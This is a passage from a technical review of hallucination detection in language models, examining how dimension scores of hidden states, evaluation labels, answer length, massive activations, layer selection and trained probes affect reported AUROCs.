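The term 1/n comes from pairing each hidden state with itself, so leaving out the self-pairs removes it. Chun and colleagues use this idea in their corrected estimator. They write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of matrix entries, and leave out any product in which rows that should be different coincide. They do the same for columns. This makes the numerator and denominator unbiased, although their ratio keeps a small bias. Some of the products involve four different rows, so the estimator needs at least four hidden states.

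On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. The approximation above gives an uncorrected ratio of about 29 for 200 points with 100 coordinates. A variant that measures the dimension around a single point recovered the true local dimension of noisy artificial data as the neighbourhood shrank, while TwoNN gave a much higher value.

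A test on Llama 3 used 483 sentences in each of nine languages. It kept the hidden state of each sentence's last token and estimated the dimension from random subsets of different sizes. The uncorrected ratio was lower for smaller subsets, while the corrected one hardly changed. With a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected ratio was much too low. It still rose towards the middle layers and then fell, as the dimension does, so comparisons between layers can be sound if every layer has the same number of points.

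The correction would help studies that collect one hidden state from each of many prompts. Without it, a group of 500 prompts tends to have a higher estimated dimension than a group of 200 just because it is larger. The correction is less suitable for the tokens of one text because it assumes the rows are independent draws, so even the corrected value could change with text length.

### When the labels also depend on length

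Even an unbiased estimate can give misleading test results if the labels favour short answers. Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, allowing gaps, in both the answer and a reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the sequence's share of the answer's words (precision) and its share of the reference's words (recall). A common rule counts an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

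In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues show how this rule penalizes correct answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered in twelve words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer is "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the score is 0.15, which the rule counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes with five words (0.33) and fails with six (0.29). ROUGE can also pass a wrong answer. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

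Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. When Mistral 7B answered Natural Questions without worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of its answers correct and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.0% correct. Three people then checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. They agreed with 40% of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Both figures would probably be higher in a random sample.

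The team also measured how strongly each detector's score correlated with answer length. The correlation for effective rank, computed from the eigenvalues of last-layer hidden states, was 0.76 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Mistral 7B. EigenScore had higher correlations, 0.83 and 0.89, although it always uses the same number of sampled answers. The Hidden Score's correlations were weaker and differed in sign (−0.19 and 0.31).

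A score that rises with length will seem to detect errors if the labels count long answers as wrong. Suppose a model gives four answers: a short correct one, a long correct one, a short wrong one and a long wrong one. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its AUROC is 0.5. If ROUGE labels the long correct answer as a hallucination, the short correct answer is the only one still labeled correct, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

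The results for Natural Questions, again without worked examples, fit this pattern. The table gives AUROCs.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE labels | Llama 3.1 8B, judge labels | Mistral 7B, ROUGE labels | Mistral 7B, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Length of the answer | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
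| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Effective rank and length have similar AUROCs under both kinds of labels. Semantic entropy is the worst of the four scores with ROUGE labels and the best with the judge's labels. The choice of labels therefore affects how the methods rank as well as their AUROCs. In another experiment, the team repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing the facts. One extra copy raised the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964.

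Worked examples reduce the problem by showing the model how short its answers should be. With five examples in the prompt, the average AUROC of effective rank for Llama over three question sets fell only from 0.707 to 0.678 when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. But with the judge's labels, the number of tokens in one answer did about as well, with an average AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral, compared with 0.678 and 0.697 for effective rank. The average length of several sampled answers did better than effective rank for both models, at 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral.

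Given these findings, the AUROCs that Wang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues reported for dimension scores may be too high, because both groups used labels based on word overlap. The inflation is probably smaller for Wang and colleagues than in the table above, because the answers shown in their paper are mostly a few words long.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that a bias shared by the score and the labels shifts the AUROC in a consistent direction instead of adding random noise. A larger test set would therefore not solve the problem. The argument also applies to other shared biases. For example, a judge model's labels and a model's stated confidence might both depend on the same features of writing style.

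Length is also a real sign of error in some settings. Wrong answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates to keep an invented answer coherent, or builds further mistakes on the first one. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) found similar effects in newer models when it tested whether scores could separate questions with a source of uncertainty in the image from clean ones. Answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 for semantic entropy.

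### Comparing answers of similar length

Counting tokens takes almost no compute, so a dimension score is worth computing only if it adds information that length doesn't provide. Dahlem and colleagues tested this on three collections of true and hallucinated answers, which the models read rather than generated. Length alone separated true from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu, which covers medical questions, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In HaluEval, almost none of the shortest answers are hallucinated and almost all of the longest are.

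They therefore used a length-controlled AUROC, which they compute in four steps.

1. Sort the answers by length and divide them into bins with equal numbers of answers. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in size.

2. Within each bin, fit a straight line that predicts the score from length, and subtract the prediction from each score.

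3. Compute the AUROC of the remaining scores in each bin.

4. Average the results, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

Suppose a hallucination score reflects only answer length. One of five short answers and four of five long answers are hallucinations. Every long answer scores higher than every short one, and the order within each group is random. There are 25 pairs of a hallucination and a correct answer. The score ranks 16 of them correctly because the hallucination is long and the correct answer is short, and it ranks one wrongly because the lengths are reversed. It gets half of the other eight right on average, so its ordinary AUROC is 20/25, or 0.8. Controlling for length lowers this to 0.5, because the AUROC within each group is 0.5.

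For HaluEval, the weights in step 4 make the result depend mostly on answers of medium length, because a bin with 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers has 2,500 pairs, while a bin with 99 of one and 1 of the other has only 99. Dahlem and colleagues consider HaluEval the most confounded of their three collections.

They applied the control to LLM-Check's hidden-state score in GPT-2, BERT, Pythia-160M and the decoder of Flan-T5, all small, older models. The score's AUROC fell by about 0.09 on average. In 7 of the 11 settings they count, it was still the best or joint-best method, with a length-controlled AUROC of 0.62 to 0.72. They used the labels to choose the score's direction in each setting, so these figures show how much signal the score contains, not how well an unsupervised detector would work. The confidence intervals are also wide, such as 0.62 to 0.81 around an AUROC of 0.71 for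 GPT-2 on HaluEval.

So length does not explain everything this score detects. But the score measures volume, so the result doesn't show that a count of directions would also detect something beyond length. Dahlem and colleagues did not repeat this test on the newer models in their study, which have up to 8 billion parameters.

Their re-test of EigenTrack gave weaker results, with length-controlled AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.63. The best were 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.62 for BERT, both on HaluEval, and most others were near 0.5. The re-test was a loose replication, as the team replaced EigenTrack's recurrent network with a linear classifier. The median answer had 7 tokens in HaluEval, 10 in TruthfulQA and 31 in MedHallu. The original detector worked best with windows of 25 to 50 tokens, so many of these answers may have been too short for it.

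*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of control to current reasoning models. It proposes a score based on directions in hidden-state space that represent doubt and certainty. This is not a dimension score, but the paper compares it with many other measures of uncertainty. The researchers divided each model's outputs into ten bins by token count, computed the AUROC in each bin, and averaged the results, weighted by bin size. The table gives these averages for Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four sets of questions.

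| Score | AUROC, all outputs | AUROC, outputs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.693 |

TokUR, which reruns the model with slightly altered weights, was the second-best method in the table before the control and the second-worst after it. The two entropy scores differ only in how they combine tokens. A longer text has more chances to contain one very uncertain token, so the highest entropy tends to rise with length, while the average has no built-in tendency to do so. Accordingly, the average lost only 0.015 under the control, compared with 0.050 for the highest entropy. Length alone still scored slightly above 0.5 because outputs in the same bin differ somewhat in length. Unlike the method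 of Dahlem and colleagues, this control has no second step to remove what length predicts within a bin.

Another way to control for length is to match the data before testing. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and correct answers within length bins, which reduced the AUROC of length to 0.50–0.53 for eight combinations of model and question set.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no recurring dependence on length among the uncertainty estimators it tested, even though the hallucination rate in one data set rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. The effect of length has to be measured for each score and data set.

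### One very large hidden state

The first token of a text, usually a special marker for the beginning, can distort a spectrum more than all the other tokens combined. In the middle layers of many language models, the norm of its hidden state becomes hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of the other tokens. Researchers call the extreme values in such a hidden state massive activations.

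Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one such hidden state forces the effective rank down. Let M be its squared length and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In an uncentred activation matrix, the largest squared singular value σ₁² is the greatest sum of squares that the hidden states can have along any one direction. Along the first hidden state's own direction, that sum is M plus whatever the others contribute, so

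σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other hidden states align with the first. If M is much larger than R, one direction holds nearly all of the total, even if α is zero.

For example, 40 perpendicular hidden states of length 1 have a participation ratio and an effective rank of 40. If we add a first hidden state of length 1,000, perpendicular to the rest, the participation ratio and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues both fall below 1.001, and the effective rank computed from singular values falls to 1.36. After centring, one direction still holds more than 99.9% of the variance, because the large hidden state is one extreme point and not a shift shared by all the points.

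This distortion can hide or exaggerate the effect of length, depending on the formula. Effective rank computed from eigenvalues would be close to one for both short and long texts. Computed from singular values, it would be 1.08 for 10 ordinary tokens, 1.36 for 40 and 10.1 for 400, so it would rise faster as texts get longer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the effect in six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. When the first token's hidden state grew, the entropy of the spectrum (the logarithm of effective rank) dropped. Across layers, changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9. In each model, this happens at the same layer for every input. The low-entropy stage typically runs from 20% to 85% of the model's depth, which includes the middle layers that many detectors use.

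They also tested whether the first token's large hidden state causes the drop in entropy. In Llama 3 8B, they removed one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer, which kept that token's hidden state at a normal size. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. An entropy of 0.02 bits means an effective rank barely above one, so in the unmodified model this measure gives almost no information about the text.

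The effect on a detector depends on how it uses the tokens. Methods that keep only the last token of each answer or prompt avoid the first token. A D-Score that included a first hidden state with 1,000 times the norm of the others would be 1 for nearly every text, unless its tolerance was also around 1,000. The Hidden Score is less sensitive because it uses logarithms. A first hidden state with 1,000 times the normal norm adds 13.8 divided by the number of tokens, which is 1.4 for 10 tokens and 0.35 for 40. This is another reason the score falls as texts get longer.

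### Outlier coordinates and remedies

A few coordinates can also be unusually large in many tokens. Centring removes the effect of such a coordinate if its value is nearly the same across tokens, but not if it varies. Suppose 4,096 independent coordinates each have a variance of 1, and there are enough points to measure them well. The participation ratio is then 4,096. If one coordinate's standard deviation rises to 100, the participation ratio falls to about 2 and the effective rank computed from eigenvalues falls to about 20, although the other 4,095 coordinates have not changed.

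The simplest remedy for a large first hidden state is to leave it out. This probably loses little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, once the hidden state has grown, it points in almost the same direction for every input. Other tokens can also have massive activations. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports them in a speech model at the first token and at two tokens about 20 positions later. Checking the norms of all the hidden states would reveal such cases.

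Another remedy is to rescale every hidden state to the same norm. In the example with 40 ordinary hidden states and one large one, this raises the participation ratio to 41, which still includes the special token as an extra direction. Rescaling also discards any information in the norms.

To correct for outlier coordinates, one can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This is preferably estimated from a large reference collection, because a short text gives a poor estimate. The division restores the participation ratio of 4,096 in the last example, but it also magnifies coordinates that contain mostly noise and makes the result depend on the choice of coordinate axes. Two studies of the same hidden states could report very different dimensions if only one rescaled the coordinates.

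## How many labels does a label-free score still need?

Computing a dimension score requires no labels, but using it to detect errors usually requires some. Fifty to a hundred labelled examples are often enough to learn whether errors go with high or low scores. Setting a threshold with a predictable false-alarm rate takes several hundred. Researchers can choose a layer without labels, but many published results come from the layer that did best on the labelled test data.

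### From a score to an alarm

An operator first has to decide which layer and which tokens to take hidden states from. Some scores also need a reference set of other answers or a cutoff, such as the tolerance in the D-Score. The operator then has to know whether high or low values are the warning sign, and how extreme a value must be to trigger an alarm. The table shows how four studies made the earlier choices.

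| Score | Layer | Tokens | Other setting | Assumed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Middle, fixed in advance | Last token of ten answers | 0.001 added to each eigenvalue | High value |
| Effective rank | Middle, fixed in advance | Last token of ten answers | None | High value |
| Local dimension | One after the peak in summed dimension | Last token of one answer | 500 neighbours from a reference set | High value |
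| D-Score | Best on the labelled test data | All tokens of one text | Tolerance | High value |

Choosing the middle layer in advance avoids tuning on the test set, but the choice still depends partly on labels. Chen and colleagues compared layers on labelled answers, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that favours middle layers. Some other settings need no labels. For example, Chen and colleagues used a running store of 3,000 unlabelled hidden states to set the limits for clipping extreme activations.

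Raimondi and colleagues describe reporting the best layer as "the standard diagnostic convention", but they advise anyone deploying the D-Score to choose the layer, tolerance and threshold on separate calibration data.

### The best of thirty useless layers

Suppose a score is pure noise at each of 30 layers, and a researcher tests it on 150 false and 150 correct answers. At any one layer the AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

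√[(150 + 150 + 1) / (12 × 150 × 150)] ≈ 0.033

On average, the highest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer's AUROC therefore averages about 0.57, and it reaches 0.60 one time in twenty. If the researcher can also reverse the score's sign at each layer, the average rises to 0.58.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so 30 layers give fewer than 30 independent chances at a high score. If they behaved like five independent layers, the best score would average 0.54. But trying several tolerances at each layer adds chances.

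Chance alone can produce a higher AUROC when one class is rare. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four hallucination detectors on two models with about 3 billion parameters, using 200 trivia questions. One model answered 12 questions correctly and the other only 5. The confidence intervals for the AUROCs were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and no detector was distinguishable from the runners-up. With so few correct answers, the best AUROC from 30 layers of pure noise would average about 0.68 for the first model and 0.77 for the second.

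The same calculation applies to the D-Score. Its published percentages imply that the FAVA test used 334 passages, half of them with errors. The best of 30 layers with random scores would exceed an AUROC of 0.59 only 5% of the time, and the D-Score reached 0.63 to 0.67, so it detects something. The RAGTruth percentages imply 482 summaries, again half with errors. The best of 30 random layers would match the D-Score's AUROC of 0.573 on Llama-2 about 8% of the time, so that result is weak evidence by itself. On the other two models the D-Score reached 0.60 or more, which is very unlikely to be chance.

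Even a small gain from selection can decide a close comparison. On Natural Questions with Mistral 7B, effective rank at Wang and colleagues' standard middle layer had an AUROC of 0.766, just below 0.768 for discrete semantic entropy. In a later comparison of sampling temperatures, they reported the best of four ways to choose layers, which raised effective rank to 0.770, just above semantic entropy.

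Some common checks miss this problem. *PARALLAX* (2026) tests every AUROC above 0.85 by resampling the test set, shuffling its labels and comparing the result with a baseline that uses only the text. The shuffling test applies a trained probe to the shuffled labels, so it would average 0.5 even if a researcher had picked the layer by its test performance. To measure the effect of that choice, the researcher would have to repeat the search over layers for each shuffle and record the best AUROC.

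Choosing the layer on data outside the test set avoids the problem but still requires labels. For each of six question-answering data sets, *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) picks the layer that does best on labelled answers from the other five and keeps that layer fixed. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* scores each layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on part of the labelled data and tests it on the rest. It then averages the predictions of probes on the five best layers.

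### Choosing a layer by its dimension

Yin and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no labels to apply. It adds up the local dimensions of all the answers at each layer and picks the layer after the one with the highest total. In Llama-2 7B, detection performance rose and fell across the layers much as the total did, but one or two layers later. They suggest, without having tested it, that the model first gathers information and then needs another layer or two to turn it into a sign of truthfulness. They found this delay using labelled results on the same four question sets they used to evaluate the detector.

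The detector did much worse in a later test. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied it with Yin and colleagues' layer rule to five question sets. The average AUROC was 0.530 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.558 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.746 and 0.764 for the two Llama-2 models in the original study. The new test also took its labels mostly from a judge model instead of word overlap, so the layer rule may not be the main cause of the drop, but it probably contributed. In these newer models the dimension often peaks twice, and the second peak, near the output, is often higher. A rule based on the highest value can therefore select a very late layer.

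Wang, Cao and colleagues propose using the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension instead. The method has five steps.

1. Run each prompt and its answer through the model, and keep the last token's hidden state at every layer.

2. At each layer, compute one TwoNN estimate from all the answers together.

3. List the layers where the estimate is higher than at both neighbouring layers, starting from the input.

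4. Look ahead w layers from each peak. Discard the peak if the estimates rise without a break from the next layer to the end of this window and finish above the peak.

5. Choose the first peak that remains, or the first peak of all if none remains.

For example, suppose w is 3 and a ten-layer model has estimates of 5, 7, 6, 8, 10, 12, 11, 9, 10 and 14. Layer 2 is a peak, but the next three values are 6, 8 and 10, so the method discards it. The next peak is layer 6, followed by 11, 9 and 10, and the method keeps it. A rule that picks the highest estimate would choose layer 10.

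If w were 7, the method would choose layer 2, because the next seven values do not rise continuously. A longer window therefore makes the filter weaker. The paper sets w to 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest, and finds that performance is mostly stable across values of w, so real curves may be less sensitive to w than this one.

This method uses dimension only to choose where to read the hidden states. A small neural network, trained on 9,000 labelled answers and validated on another 1,000, then detects errors. The results therefore do not show that a high or low dimension signals an error.

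The table compares the first effective peak with the six criteria that Wang, Cao and colleagues rejected. It gives the average AUROC of the trained detector over the five question sets.

| Layer chosen by | Labels needed to choose | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | No | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Highest TwoNN estimate | No | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Highest effective rank | No | 0.686 | 0.739 |
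| Lowest curvature (straightest path from token to token) | No | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Largest training gradient relative to the weights | Yes | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Most consistent training gradient | Yes | 0.603 | 0.744 |

Choosing the layer at the first peak clearly works better than the two rules based on the highest dimension. Its advantage over validation loss, the detector's prediction error on the validation answers, is less than 0.001 for Llama and 0.007 for Mistral. On two sets of summaries, the advantage was 0.017 and 0.060, while on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model validation loss did slightly better. Using the peak also saves little work here, because training the detector requires labels anyway. Finding the peak took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, while training and validating a detector at every layer took about 30 seconds. A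 fairer comparison would be with the layer that has the highest AUROC on the validation answers, since AUROC is the measure the paper reports.

Wang, Cao and colleagues think the first peak marks the layer that holds the most abstract meaning, while the later peak reflects surface details needed to predict the next word. Their evidence is modest. Probes for whether a sentence contained an out-of-place word scored 0.825 at the chosen layer and 0.817 to 0.823 at the six layers around it. Probes for news topics scored between 0.982 and 0.984 at all seven layers.

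The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Llama-3.1 8B often kept writing after it had answered, up to the limit of 30 tokens. One of its answers began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". Taking the hidden state at the end of the first sentence raised EigenScore's average AUROC for this model from 0.550 to 0.776, and local dimension's from 0.530 to 0.584. A rule that looks for the first full stop can find this position without labels.

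### Does a high or a low value signal an error?

An AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7, but only if you know to reverse the score. Wang, Cao and colleagues tested predictive entropy, a score based on the probabilities of sampled answers, on a Llama model. Its AUROC was 0.710 on one question set and 0.360 on another. When they cut the answers after the first sentence, the second figure rose to 0.788, so a change in how the answers ended was enough to reverse the score's direction.

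Dahlem and colleagues found that a spectral score can change sign between benchmarks. They studied attention weights, not the dimension of hidden states. Their main score, conductance, is low if attention concentrates on a few tokens and high if it spreads widely. In HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinated answers fell in the lowest third by conductance. In MedHallu, 45.1% fell in the highest third. By chance, each third would contain about 33%. The effect was much weaker in MedHallu. Hallucinated answers also tend to be longer in HaluEval and slightly shorter in MedHallu, which could contribute to the reversal, although Dahlem and colleagues report that its direction holds when they control for length.

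Dahlem and colleagues recommend using 50 to 100 labelled examples to set the sign for a real detector. The sign may still be wrong for some texts, because it was the same across groups of answers of different lengths in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and data set.

Wang, Cao and colleagues' tests of hidden-state scores show no comparable reversal between benchmarks. Across two models and five question sets, neither EigenScore nor local dimension fell below 0.49. This is limited evidence that local dimension keeps its sign, because it was often so close to 0.5 that it had no clear sign. The sign can also depend on the layer, as in the study of implausible sentences, so an operator who changes the layer should check the sign again.

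The stronger the score, the more reliably 50 to 100 labeled examples will show its sign. If the true AUROC is 0.7 and half the examples are errors, 50 examples will give the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.6, the risk is about 11% with 50 examples and 4% with 100. If only 10 of the 100 are errors, the risk rises to about 15%.

### Setting the threshold

Setting a threshold takes more labels than determining the score's sign, because the threshold depends on the most extreme scores. Suppose an operator wants to flag only 5% of correct answers and chooses a threshold that flags 5 of 100 answers known to be correct. The true false-alarm rate could easily be from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 correct answers, it would probably be between 4% and 6%. Estimating how many errors the threshold catches requires labelled errors as well.

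An operator without labels could flag the highest 5% of scores. This fixes the number of alarms, but the operator still wouldn't know how many are false.

The D-Score is a whole number, so a threshold may not produce exactly the desired rate, and Raimondi and colleagues use the threshold that comes closest. Text length also affects the score, so they suggest calibrating separately for texts of different lengths. With four length groups, an operator would need about four times as many labels.

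Good calibration cannot make up for a weak score. At its best on FAVA, the D-Score caught 18% of passages with errors and wrongly flagged 5% of truthful ones. If 200 of every 1,000 passages contained errors, it would catch 36 of them and wrongly flag 40 truthful passages.

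## Are trained probes more reliable?

Trained probes detect errors much better than dimension scores when the test data resemble the training data, with AUROCs often above 0.9 on benchmarks that supply the answers. On a different kind of data, probes can fall to chance, and a label-free score may do just as well. A few hundred labelled examples from the intended task can be enough for a probe to outperform the label-free score.

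### A shift in position

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* gives the most detailed account of what such a probe detects. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters processed existing responses, both factual and hallucinated, from three data sets instead of generating their own. The probe was a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Its average AUROC was 0.952, and a small neural network did no better.

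The researchers then subtracted the average hidden state of the factual responses from that of the hallucinated ones to get a single direction, δ. Scoring responses only by their position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834. Text length doesn't explain the probe's performance, because removing what length predicts changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When the researchers removed δ from every hidden state, the AUROC fell to 0.499.

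That last result shows that a linear probe depends on the shift δ, but it can't rule out a difference in spread. Without δ, the two groups have the same average, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives every coordinate a weight of zero. It would perform at chance even if the hallucinated responses spread over twice as many directions as the factual ones.

The paper also compares the spread of the two groups directly. On TruthfulQA, the correlation between their 20 largest eigenvalues was 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. But both lists are sorted from largest to smallest, so they would almost always be strongly correlated. For example, the spectra 1, 1/2, 1/3, … and 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, each with 20 values, have a correlation of 0.96, although their participation ratios are 8.1 and 2.4. Comparing the two groups' participation ratios would be a better test.

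### Why a dimension score can miss the shift

Suppose a text has hidden states h₁ to hₙ with mean m, and a false claim adds the same vector δ to each of them. The mean becomes m + δ, so centring gives

(hᵢ + δ) − (m + δ) = hᵢ − m

If the activations differ only by a shift in their mean, the covariance matrix and every dimension computed from it stay the same. An uncentred measure such as the D-Score can change, but it also responds to anything else that moves the mean, including the subject of the text.

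Pooling hidden states from many texts makes the shift visible, but only as one extra direction. Suppose a share p of the points shifts by δ, and both groups have the same covariance C around their own means. The overall mean moves by pδ, which leaves the shifted group's mean at (1 − p)δ from it and the other group's mean at −pδ. Weighting each group by its share, the differences between the means add

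p(1 − p)²δδᵀ + (1 − p)p²δδᵀ = p(1 − p)δδᵀ

to the covariance, which becomes C + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

Take 100 directions with a variance of 1 each, and shift half the points by a distance of 10 along one of them. The shift adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 to that direction's variance. The participation ratio falls from 100 to

(26 + 99)² / (26² + 99) ≈ 20

A shift this large would let a probe separate the two groups almost perfectly. But the low dimension would show only that the pool contains two groups, not which points belong to each. It also wouldn't show which group is larger, because p(1 − p) is the same for p and 1 − p. Pools with 10% and 90% false answers would both have a participation ratio of about 60.

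Real shifts are much smaller. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the two groups' averages were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along δ. In the example with 100 directions, a shift of that size lowers the participation ratio only from 100 to 99.7, while a classifier that used the right direction would have an AUROC of about 0.86.

This argument applies less to local dimension, which is estimated by comparing each answer with a reference collection. If an answer shifts but the collection does not, the answer's distances to its neighbours change, which can change the estimate.

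### Comparisons on supplied answers

The largest gaps between probes and measures of spread come from benchmarks that supply both a true and a false answer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares a linear probe with EigenScore, a measure of spread, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Across four data sets, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000, and EigenScore's from 0.433 to 0.529. The probe's results are from its best layer in each case, which favours it slightly but can't explain a gap of this size.

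Aiersilan points out a more basic reason the comparison was unfair to EigenScore. The probe read the hidden state of the supplied answer, while EigenScore measured the spread of ten new answers that the model generated from the prompt alone, so it had no information about the supplied answer. If a benchmark pairs "Paris" and "Berlin" as answers to the same question, EigenScore gives both the same score, apart from sampling noise. No measure of uncertainty about the question could do better than chance on such pairs. Aiersilan expects sampling methods to recover much of their reported performance when the model writes the answers being judged.

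*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* also evaluated other detectors on supplied responses, and reports an average AUROC of 0.565 for EigenScore. LLM-Check's AUROC was exactly 0.500 on all three data sets, as it would be if the detector gave every response the same score. The study used only the last token's hidden state, and spread across tokens can't be measured from a single token. The researchers say their results don't call into question the published figures for detectors designed to work during generation.

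### PARALLAX and clues in the text

Supplied answers can also make a probe look better than it is. If the false answers in a benchmark differ in style from the true ones, a probe can learn the style. *PARALLAX* checked for this by comparing 22 detectors with a baseline that uses only the similarity in wording between hallucinated and reference answers. The baseline reached 0.98 on HaluEval without any access to a model, while DRIFT, the paper's own probe on differences between layers, reached 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers, DRIFT fell to 0.62.

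*PARALLAX* ran all the detectors on Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives some of the AUROCs for TruthfulQA, RAGTruth and HaluBench. RAGTruth responses should follow the supplied documents, and HaluBench covers questions from several fields. SAPLMA is a standard probe from 2023. "Activation variance" is a classifier trained on how much each coordinate varies across ten sampled answers.

| Detector | Trained on labels | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
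|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | Yes | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model judges its own answer | No | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Wording only | No | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |

The two probes clearly beat EigenScore on TruthfulQA and HaluBench. But much of their performance on TruthfulQA could come from wording, since the text baseline scores only 0.04 to 0.06 lower. On HaluBench, the paper's results table gives the text baseline 0.77, although the paper describes the dataset as free of this problem and puts the baseline near 0.5. The probes still score about 0.14 higher than the 0.77 in the table.

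The paper concludes that no detector works on RAGTruth and gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all 22, but its table shows 0.78 for activation variance. This is the most interesting result for dimension research because the detector measures spread, although it treats each coordinate separately and needs labels. The same detector scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which is hard to interpret. The researchers explain that the false answers there are popular myths, which a model repeats confidently and with little variation. But a classifier trained on TruthfulQA should have learned to reverse the sign, so there may be a problem with how they trained or scored it.

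The figures for EigenScore are also uncertain. The main text describes ten random samples per prompt, but an appendix says all generation used temperature 0, which would leave EigenScore almost no variation to measure.

### When the model writes the answers

In one comparison, a trained probe performed worse than local dimension. Yin and colleagues trained the probe, SAPLMA, on 3,000 labelled answers from each question set. Its average AUROC was 0.614 for Llama-2 7B and 0.618 for the 13B model, compared with 0.746 and 0.764 for local dimension.

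Their classifier may have been a weak one, because it was a neural network with several layers, and a flexible classifier can memorize 3,000 examples of 4,096 numbers each. Local dimension also depends on choosing a good layer. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that its rule for choosing one did not reliably pick the informative layers, which lowered AUROC considerably. Its advantage over a probe may therefore not hold for other models and question sets.

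EigenScore's results also vary widely when it is used as intended, on answers from the model itself. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.74 for two 7-billion-parameter models on eight question sets. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) reports averages of 0.518 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.537 for Qwen-3 8B. EigenScore can therefore do better than its near-chance results on supplied answers, but even its better results are well below those of a probe on familiar data.

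### Reading the answer with a second model

Probes normally use hidden states from the model that wrote the answer, so they don't work on closed models and each probe is tied to one model. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) removes this restriction by having a separate open model, the observer, read the finished answer. The method uses four steps to check whether an answer's source documents support it.

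1. Run the documents, the question and the answer through the observer once, without generating anything.

2. Take the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer and average them.

3. Standardize each coordinate and keep the 512 leading principal components.

4. Apply a logistic regression, trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses that people had annotated.

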